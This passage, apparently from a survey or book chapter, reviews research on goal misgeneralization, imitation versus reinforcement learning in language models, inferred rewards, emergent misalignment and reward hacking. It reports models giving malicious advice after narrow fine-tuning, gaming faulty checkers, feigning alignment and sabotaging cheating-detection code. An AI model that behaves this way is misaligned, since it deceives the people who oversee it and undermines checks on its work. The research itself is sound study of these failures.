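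Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which the model wasn't trained on the task. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. The instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question first, so goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on optimising a reward.

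### Training on the levels with the most regret

If a few levels with a displaced coin can correct the goal, a training method could search for such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed when this works in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can lose a substantial amount of true reward there by pursuing the proxy goal.

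Suppose a mouse's return in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. In practice, ordinary training only approximately maximises the average return, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible value, it may produce this policy. The first theorem shows that such a policy can lose a great deal once most mazes are distinguishing.

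With *minimax regret* training, a policy learns to minimize its worst-case regret instead. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible return there minus the policy's own. During training, an adversary picks the mazes where regret is highest. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in any maze, and at most ε on average over any mix of mazes it meets later. This result, the second theorem, holds for every proxy goal, including ones the designer hasn't thought of.

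Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, while the third had keys and chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way on random levels generalised correctly only when enough of those levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy: about 10% in the first and third worlds, and 1% in the second. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't hold for every environment.

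With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods tested generalised correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced, ACCEL, also edits levels to create similar ones. When combined with an exact calculation of the best possible return, it was highly robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Such a calculation is rarely available in practice, so the usual substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved so far in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance where chests were scarce. The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. When the original training levels included none, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create them.

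The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels, where an inferred reward is least reliable. If the inferred reward penalised speeding near yellow vans, minimax regret training would produce a policy that reliably slowed near them. The training can correct a policy that fails to pursue the reward, but it cannot fix a reward that was wrongly inferred from the data.

### Asking a mentor

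An agent could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent do this in 1,000 levels with displaced coins. Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor, which was a second agent trained on such levels, chose the action.

Five of their rules requested help when the agent's action probabilities suggested that it was unsure, and all five did better than the agent acting alone. But with these rules, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments did significantly better, probably because help then often came before the agent had passed the coin. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features only matched random asking.

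To find out how well a rule for asking for help could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two such rules on the test levels themselves, which would be impossible in most real uses. Both did far better than asking at random. The first rule received the game's images, and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the original agent's internal features, and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second rule tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

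Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. The agent's training reward came only from coins, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could earn the reward without learning to recognise it. If the network doesn't represent the coin, putting the coin elsewhere wouldn't make the agent less certain about what to do.

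## What language models pick up from imitating demonstrations

The CoinRun agent's network may never have represented a coin. A language model already has representations of most things the demonstrations mention before it sees them, because its developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text. This prior knowledge can protect it from some spurious correlates, but it can also introduce new ones.

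### From roads to text

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the demonstrations are example answers instead of recorded drives, and each token is an action. Good answers tend to share a confident style, a tidy format and a certain length. A model can lower its training error by copying these features, even though none of them makes an answer correct.

The model's own earlier words can mislead it much as the brake light misled network A. In the demonstrations, a confident opening usually comes before a correct explanation because the writer knew the subject. When the model wrote the opening itself, the confidence is no longer evidence of knowledge. If the model continues as if it were, it makes the same mistake as the cloned driver who treats being on the north road as evidence that the bridge is clear.

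The analogy with driving doesn't extend to the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the dynamics of text as known and deterministic, so that only the reward is missing. The model can also practise without a simulator, although something still has to judge the results. The dynamics are no longer fully known when the model uses tools or talks to a person whose replies it can't calculate.

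Prior knowledge is the other big difference. If children and vans always appear together, a new network has no reason to slow for the children rather than the vans. A pretrained model does, because its training text contains many reasons to slow down for children and few for vans.

### The manner of a stronger model

In 2023, many developers hoped to catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

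Imitation models trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did no better than the models they started from on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of these answers didn't improve the results, but starting from a larger model did. When asked how one type of learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

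This looks like causal confusion with style as the correlate, but the smaller models' lack of knowledge explains much of it. ChatGPT's answers drew on facts that the smaller models had never learned, and a model that can't reproduce the facts can still lower its training error by reproducing the tone. This would fall in Spencer and colleagues' "hard" regime, where the learner can't represent the expert's policy. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about Wikipedia topics brought a model's accuracy on similar questions much closer to ChatGPT's.

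Those models are long out of date, but part of what SFT teaches still seems to be form. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result in which only ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning scores. The model presumably learned to lay out its reasoning in steps and could already do the rest. The survey also cites evidence that models trained on worked reasoning can combine simple skills to solve unfamiliar problems, so SFT teaches more than form.

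### New names for the same moves

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) under changed conditions. In one task, a model had to write an equation that makes 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the rule in both cases. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left".

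They also changed the model's visual input, switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same amount of computation. The card rows in the table give the percentage of games solved, the direction rows give the percentage of correct steps, and the last row gives the score on a navigation benchmark.

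| Change in the test | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards shown in images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, streets shown in images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

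The most striking result is in the third row, where further SFT almost completely destroyed the starting model's existing ability to use the new direction words.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt told the model to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, and the SFT model never succeeded. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The same model solved 93% of these puzzles, which showed that it could still play but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

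This is a very clear case of causal confusion. The instruction determines what each move is called, but it was the same in every training example, so the model could fit the data without using it. The robots that reached for the can of coke instead of the spoon had also learned to ignore an instruction. Network A's error was different because it relied on an irrelevant input rather than neglecting a relevant one.

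The remedy was again to vary the data. Lin and colleagues gave the four commands random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt, so the model had to use the prompt to produce the right commands. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. "Worked reasoning" means the example answers included the steps leading to the move.

| Training | Old commands | Numbered commands | Fake version | Larger grid, two boxes |
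|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 0 | 9 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 3 | 28 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 0 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 0 | 10 |

Varied commands stopped the model from ignoring the instruction but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which it also needed the worked reasoning. Ignoring the instruction doesn't explain every failure, however. On the card game, after ordinary SFT, the same Qwen model solved about a quarter of the games with new card values but only 1% of the fake version, so it wasn't simply applying the old rule.

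Early in SFT, the models usually followed the new instructions, but they lost this ability as training continued. The ability therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning on narrow demonstrations gradually weakened it. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point preserved some of the ability, but less than training on varied commands did.

### A checked answer is not an inferred reward

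In Chu and colleagues' RL runs, a program checked each answer and supplied the reward, so the reward was not inferred from demonstrations. The experiment compares a learner with access to the true reward to one that has only example answers. RL's success there is therefore no evidence for premise 4, that inferring a reward avoids dependence on spurious correlates. Testing that premise would require inferring a reward from the same example answers that SFT uses, training a second model on that reward, and then testing both models under changed rules.

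The correct reward doesn't fully explain RL's advantage either. During training, the checker always counted a jack as 10, so a model that ignored the rule in the prompt could have earned the full reward, just as the CoinRun agent could by running right. One possible explanation is that RL mostly strengthens answers the model already gives. Lin and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that RL leaves a model closer to its starting point than SFT does. If this is the reason, RL improved the model's arithmetic and navigation while the model kept using the instructions in its prompt.

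RL's advantage also depended on the set-up. In the text version of the card game, the model could revise its answer after feedback from the checker. With up to ten attempts, RL raised its success under the new card values by about 6 percentage points, but with one attempt the gain was about half a point. RL failed completely when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, because the model rambled and the checker had nothing to score. RL also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

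### More answers and longer training

Some of SFT's apparent weakness relative to RL comes from training it on less data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but RL had used eight generated answers per problem. When they gave SFT the same total number of answers, about 138,000, it did about as well as RL. Roughly 98,000 of those answers were wrong, but including them still helped, perhaps because many contained correct intermediate steps.

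Answer format may explain part of the original gap. After SFT on single answers from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score much higher, so the model was probably not giving its answers in a format the scoring program could read.

What a model learns from demonstrations also depends on how long it trains. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on a coding test from 37.5% to 55.1%. Even training on solutions to a toy arithmetic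 game improved both scores, probably because the solutions demonstrated habits such as checking a step and going back. Weaker models trained on the same mathematics solutions wrote longer answers without reasoning much better, apparently because they had copied only the length.

RL still generalises better than SFT in some comparisons. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tests models on abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some evidence). For one model, RL with a reward for correct answers beat SFT on synthetic explanations in every held-out task, and for another it did so in 9 of 11. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in models that handle images and text, but attributes the difference to the training data and proposes filtering the data for SFT.

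The results that favour SFT also depend partly on RL. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model that RL had already trained on each task. Hou and colleagues drew 90% of their best dataset, which produced better general reasoning than RL, from the RL-trained version of the same model. These experiments show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that the examples would have been as good if they had been produced without a reward.

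### From insecure code to bank robbery

In the Sokoban experiment, SFT taught the model to ignore something it should have used. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on tasks unlike those in its training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*.

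Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on incorrect advice about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank.

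Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question didn't become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. After further training on about 200 harmless examples, a model trained on insecure code no longer showed misalignment on these questions.

### Giving the examples a reason

What a model learns from bad examples depends partly on how they are described in the prompt. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code caused less misalignment when the user gave an educational reason for wanting it. A simple calculation shows why a reason might matter. Suppose a reader initially thinks an assistant is a thousand times more likely to be well-meaning than malicious, and that a malicious one is ten times more likely to slip a vulnerability into code without mentioning it. Each such example multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so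 after three examples the two are equally likely. But if the user asked for vulnerable code to use in a security class, either assistant would write it, so the odds of malice would stay at one to a thousand even after 6,000 examples.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out in testing. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions. A similar-looking prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect.

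Their explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. They also trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often in capitals, so the instruction had separated two traits that appeared together in every example.

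Inoculated models still gave rare malicious answers, and a system prompt about code security could make them more frequent. The method also requires someone to know what to warn about, although the description can be quite general. For a model trained to misbehave whenever a secret token appeared, mentioning "an unusual token" was enough.

### A spurious feature or a judgement of character

Emergent misalignment has the same basic structure as the yellow van problem. "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user whatever they ask" both fit the training examples and differ only in other situations. But malice is a possible reason for the output, while the van and the brake light were part of the input. A model that becomes malicious in general behaves as though it had inferred the demonstrator's character from a few acts and applied it elsewhere, which is more like inverse reinforcement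 learning than copying. A policy that had only copied the coding habit would do less harm.

Some evidence from inside the models supports the character account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned models. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

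*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced similar features in open models to stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps the training data has to show the assistant itself behaving badly, though the difference could also come from the text being synthetic.

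Other results don't fit the idea of a single bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse* proposes that training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment with examples of unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, which give little reason to infer an evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers, so the effect depends on the model's prior associations as well as on the examples.

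Wang and colleagues also caused the effect without a demonstrator, by using RL to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. The reasoning of some resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona. If a model infers a character in this setting, it is one that would earn the reward.

Explanatory prompts also work where character plays no part, so their success doesn't settle the question. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and all the others were neutral or negative. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

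An engineer would look for trouble in different places under the two accounts. The link between ambiance and high scores could be found by counting how often they occur together in the restaurant reviews. The link between insecure code and malice doesn't appear in the 6,000 coding examples, because they only show the assistant writing code. The model learned that association in pretraining.

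## Rewards inferred from demonstrations in language models

Developers can infer a reward from example answers and train a model on that reward, instead of training the model to copy the answers. Since 2024, several groups have done this with the kind of examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their comparisons with SFT are more relevant to premise 4, that inferring a reward avoids dependence on spurious correlates, than Chu and colleagues' experiments with checked answers.

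### One extra term in the loss

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a form of inverse soft Q-learning that differs from SFT by a single term. Averaged over the tokens of the example answers, it minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ [log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²,

where v is a learned value for the text so far and s′ is the text with the new token added. The first part is the SFT loss, so setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy and the value function imply. With γ = 1, it is the same token-level reward that Li and colleagues recovered from SFT.

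SFT treats each token as a separate prediction, but the extra term ties a token's probability to the value of the text that follows. For example, if γ is 1 and the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero only if writing that token lowers the value by 0.69, because log 0.5 = −0.69.

The basic method needs only the recorded examples, so it takes little more compute than SFT. On the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested it on summarisation, translation and mathematics, using models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Task scores improved slightly over SFT, and the answers became noticeably more varied. The gains were larger when the training set was small or the answers were long.

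Letting the model practise on its own answers added variety but hardly improved task scores. The suggested reason is that a model can't take back a token it has written. A robot can learn through practice to steer back towards the middle of the road, but within a single answer there is often no similar way to recover that the model could learn.

They also checked whether the inferred reward tracks answer quality, using a version of the method that trained on some of the model's own answers. The rank correlation between reward and task score was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics problems. When the log-probabilities of an SFT model were used instead of the reward, the correlation was always within 0.05 of zero. The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, while the score for mathematics depends only on the final number. The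 reward therefore reflected wording more than correctness, so it would not help much with a model that copies an expert's tone but gets the facts wrong.

### Rewarding the author instead of the answer

A discriminator can supply a reward for text much as it does for robots. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) trains one to estimate the probability D that an answer belongs to the better of two sets. It then uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which is also the training reward in adversarial IRL.

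Comparing the demonstrations with the model's own answers is the obvious choice, but it can reward style regardless of whether an answer is harmless or helpful. GPT-4 wrote these demonstrations, and the models in training were much smaller (GPT-2 for a harmlessness task and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for a helpfulness task), so a discriminator can tell their answers apart by GPT-4's preferred verbs or formatting. This is the same problem as the gripper colour in Żołna and colleagues' experiments, except that a language model can adopt GPT-4's verbs, so an optimiser can increase the spurious reward.

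Sun and van der Schaar avoid comparing answers by different authors. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Because the two models are closely related, most of the difference between their answers should come from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues similarly subtract a half-trained checkpoint from the finished model.

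They used the reward to pick the best of several answers from the SFT model, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answer with the SFT model's ordinary one. On the harmlessness task, the chosen answer won 68% of comparisons and lost 18%. On the helpfulness task, it won 93% and lost 3%. Answers chosen with a reward learned from human preferences did much worse on harmlessness, winning 49% and losing 25%, and about as well on helpfulness, winning 94% and losing 2%.

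These margins probably overstate the value of the inferred reward. The selected answer had the advantage of many attempts, and the model that judged the answers had also written the demonstrations. The remedy also can't remove a spurious feature that the model has already learned from SFT. If fine-tuning made the model sound more confident without making it more accurate, the discriminator will learn that confidence distinguishes the better set.

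### A critic that learns with the policy

Example answers often leave out the reasoning behind them. A model that reasons before answering could reach the same answer through a vast number of chains of reasoning, and SFT on the answer alone would have to sum the probabilities of them all. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids that sum by using IRL. It starts from an update that raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers that of the policy's, much as maximum entropy IRL compares the features of recorded and modelled drives.

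In RARO, one language model serves as both the policy and a critic. The critic is given an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and either tries to pick the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a point for being right, the policy gets a point when the critic picks its answer, and both can get part of a point for a tie. Comparing pairs matters because a critic that judged single answers would have to guess once the policy wrote as well as the expert, which would make the reward mostly noise. The critic also keeps training on old answers so that it can still recognise earlier mistakes.

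Cai and colleagues compared RARO with SFT and other methods that use the same demonstrations and no answer checker. RARO was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than these baselines on a game of making 24 from four numbers, where it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker. It was 8.2 points more accurate than the baselines on harder mathematics. In poetry writing, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than theirs.

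The number game resembles the card game in which Chu and colleagues changed the value of the face cards, so the same test could be applied to RARO. However, these evaluations keep the rules unchanged and measure performance on the tasks the models were trained for.

### Demonstrations as a check on the checker

Even when a program can check answers, demonstrations can show which kinds of correct answer people want. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) use both signals in *Right in the Right Way*. Their method, VARL, multiplies the correctness score by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the answer, so an incorrect answer gets a reward of zero and a correct one gets the discriminator's estimate.

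Suppose people fix a bug with a small edit 90% of the time and rewrite the program 10% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. The best discriminator gives a small edit a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 of coming from a person, and a rewrite 0.1. A correct small edit therefore earns nine times the reward of a correct rewrite, until the policy starts making more small edits and the discriminator adjusts.

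The bug-fixing experiments used 22,000 human corrections to Python programs. Models trained only to pass the tests often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. Models trained with SFT made small, human-looking edits but struggled to make the programs work. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as people's. In story writing, where a language model's preference between stories replaced the tests, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

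Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's reward without the tests. Its edits were small too, but its accuracy didn't improve. All the demonstrations were working corrections, so the discriminator could have learned to recognise working programs. Instead it learned to recognise small edits, which are easier to detect. This is some of the clearest evidence from language models against premise 4, because the inferred reward had much the same weakness as the copied policy.

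In another experiment, the checker was faulty and the model could score well by exploiting it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat, while VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little cheating. The discriminator presumably helps because the cheats don't look like anything in the human demonstrations. It would help much less if they contained the same shortcut.

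### Eight features and forty-four weights

The rewards discussed so far come from large networks, which are hard to inspect. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built one small enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers. Two are a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's ratings of the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness, five measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics, and one is the answer's length in tokens divided by 2,048.

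A logistic discriminator then learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers. It uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, giving 44 weights plus a constant. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. A reader can look up how much each feature contributes, but still has to work out what each topic is about because an algorithm finds the topics.

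The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. Each audience had its own reward, and a single policy served both. As PARED trained the policy, it kept refitting the discriminator to the policy's recent answers.

Wiliński and colleagues compared each trained model with the original on 400 new prompts per audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a disagreement between its two verdicts counted as a tie. The table gives each trained model's win rate over the original in percent, excluding ties. DPO treated the demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own as rejected ones. The "ratings only" row shows the model trained by reinforcement learning on the average of Gemma's two ratings, with no reward inferred from the demonstrations.

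| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| Ratings only | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

On its own, PARED's inferred reward did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations. The difference came from the children's prompts, where SFT had a win rate of 85.8% and PARED had 68.7%. PARED also did no better than Gemma's ratings alone, so the demonstrations seem to have added little to the ratings in this setting.

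After SFT, training on PARED's inferred reward raised the win rate to 85.8%, while training on the ratings alone lowered it to 73.8%. The demonstrations apparently helped by showing how to balance the ratings against the other features. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than SFT (64.6% compared with 57.9%), and using both gave 65.5%.

This pattern did not hold everywhere. When the policy was a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, SFT followed by PARED won 61.8%, but SFT followed by training on the ratings alone won 75.9%. With Qwen on a different set of prompts and demonstrations, PARED alone won 71.7%, SFT followed by PARED 66.6% and SFT alone 56.1%. Each replication fitted new rewards, so these results show that the method can work in other settings but don't test whether an inferred reward transfers.

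The improvement after SFT also didn't come from imitating the demonstrations more closely, at least on the eight features. The judge preferred the policy's answers even though their measured distance from the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during the main PARED run.

### Longer and longer answers

The change in answer length is more relevant to distribution shift. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the reward once, froze it and then trained the SFT model on it. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The resulting model's win rate over the original model was only 58.1%, well below that of SFT alone.

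The frozen reward's weights explain why the answers grew longer. For adults, length had a weight of 2.57 and its square a weight of 2.75. Lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore multiplied the estimated odds that it was a demonstration by more than ten, before counting interactions with other features. By the end, the discriminator scored the policy's answer higher than the expert's in about 92% of pairs, even though the policy's answers looked less like the demonstrations than before.

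As with the rubbish bags and Tien and colleagues' spinning arm, the optimiser had moved outside the range of examples behind the reward.

When the researchers kept refitting the reward, the average length reached only 648 tokens. Refitting trained the discriminator to distinguish the long answers from the demonstrations, which reduced the reward it gave for length. This works for the same reason it works with the bags. GPT-5.1 could have written answers of 1,480 tokens but usually didn't, so the demonstrations contain evidence against answers that long.

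Removing length from the features also avoided the problem. The table gives win rates over the original model in percent. The researchers evaluated the runs with length separately from the runs without it, so the frozen and refitted columns are easier to compare than the rows.

| Starting point | Length among the features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | yes | 67.0 | 72.1 |
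| Original model | no | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| SFT model | yes | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| SFT model | no | 83.7 | 84.6 |

With length removed as a feature, the inferred reward did well even without SFT, and freezing it made little difference. If the separate evaluations are comparable, removing length helped the original model more than refitting the reward did. A reward that has to change whenever the policy changes is also a weak basis for premise 2, which requires a reward that a learner can optimise anew. The frozen reward without length comes closer to meeting that premise, but someone had to suspect that length was a problem before removing it.

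All of the demonstrations came from language models, so PARED hasn't been shown to learn from people, despite the paper's title. A single model judged the answers, and it may favour certain styles or lengths. Leaving out ties makes the win rates look higher. Counting each tie as half a win would give 73.9% for SFT, 66.8% for PARED and 81.3% for both. The order is the same, but none of these figures reflects how much results would vary between training runs.

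### The same trouble with preferences

Rewards learned from preferences have a longer history of favouring length. Raters often prefer the more detailed of two answers, and a reward model can learn to score the longer one higher whether or not the detail is useful. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference-based rewards in their experiments.

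Preferences avoid one problem with demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar point out that both answers in a preference pair usually come from the same model, so a reward model can't rank them by identifying their source. Its errors are more likely to come from the raters' tastes, whereas a discriminator trained to separate demonstrations from model outputs can be misled by anything that distinguishes the two.

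Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward too hard. A large reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the training data for smaller ones. The researchers then optimised the smaller rewards and tracked the large model's score as the true one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, which measures how much the policy has changed. When they selected the best of n answers, the true score approximately followed

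d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Meanwhile, the score under the smaller reward keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of the form d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

Li and colleagues prove a text counterpart to the worst-case bound on regret. Suppose an inferred reward is wrong by at most ε on any token, and answers are at most H tokens long. If training raises the total inferred reward by m, the total true reward rises by at least m − 2Hε. For 500-token answers and an error of 0.01 per token, the total inferred reward must rise by more than 10 before the bound guarantees any increase in the true reward.

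Some reward models now use causal ideas to limit the influence of features such as length. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group answers by a suspected spurious correlate and penalise the reward model if its internal representations differ between the groups. This makes it harder for the reward to depend on length, but someone has to specify the correlate, and the penalty may remove useful information if some questions need longer answers.

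In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) change the data used to train the reward model. They use a language model to identify the qualities that matter for a question and to write new pairs of answers. In some pairs, one answer is worse in a respect that matters, such as accuracy. In others, the answers differ only in irrelevant respects, and the label is a tie. Nobody has to list the spurious features, but the method relies on the language model to identify which qualities matter.

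Both methods learn from comparisons. With demonstrations, a developer can do something similar by leaving out a feature, as Wiliński and colleagues did with length. Damani and colleagues also control what their discriminator sees. In story writing, it reads a short description of the story rather than the full text. Wiliński and colleagues report that discriminators that read the full text exploited length and made training unstable.

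### When cheating changes more than the task

A flawed reward can also affect a model's behaviour on tasks where that reward plays no part. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of this, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). The flawed rewards came from automatic checks on programming tasks, not from IRL.

They first taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating on such checks, for example by making a program exit early so that the tests seem to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although the training did not directly reward any of this. When they asked it to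 help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment, although the model still cheated. This inoculation effect also reduces emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning. It suggests that the harm depends partly on how the model interprets cheating, as well as on the reward.

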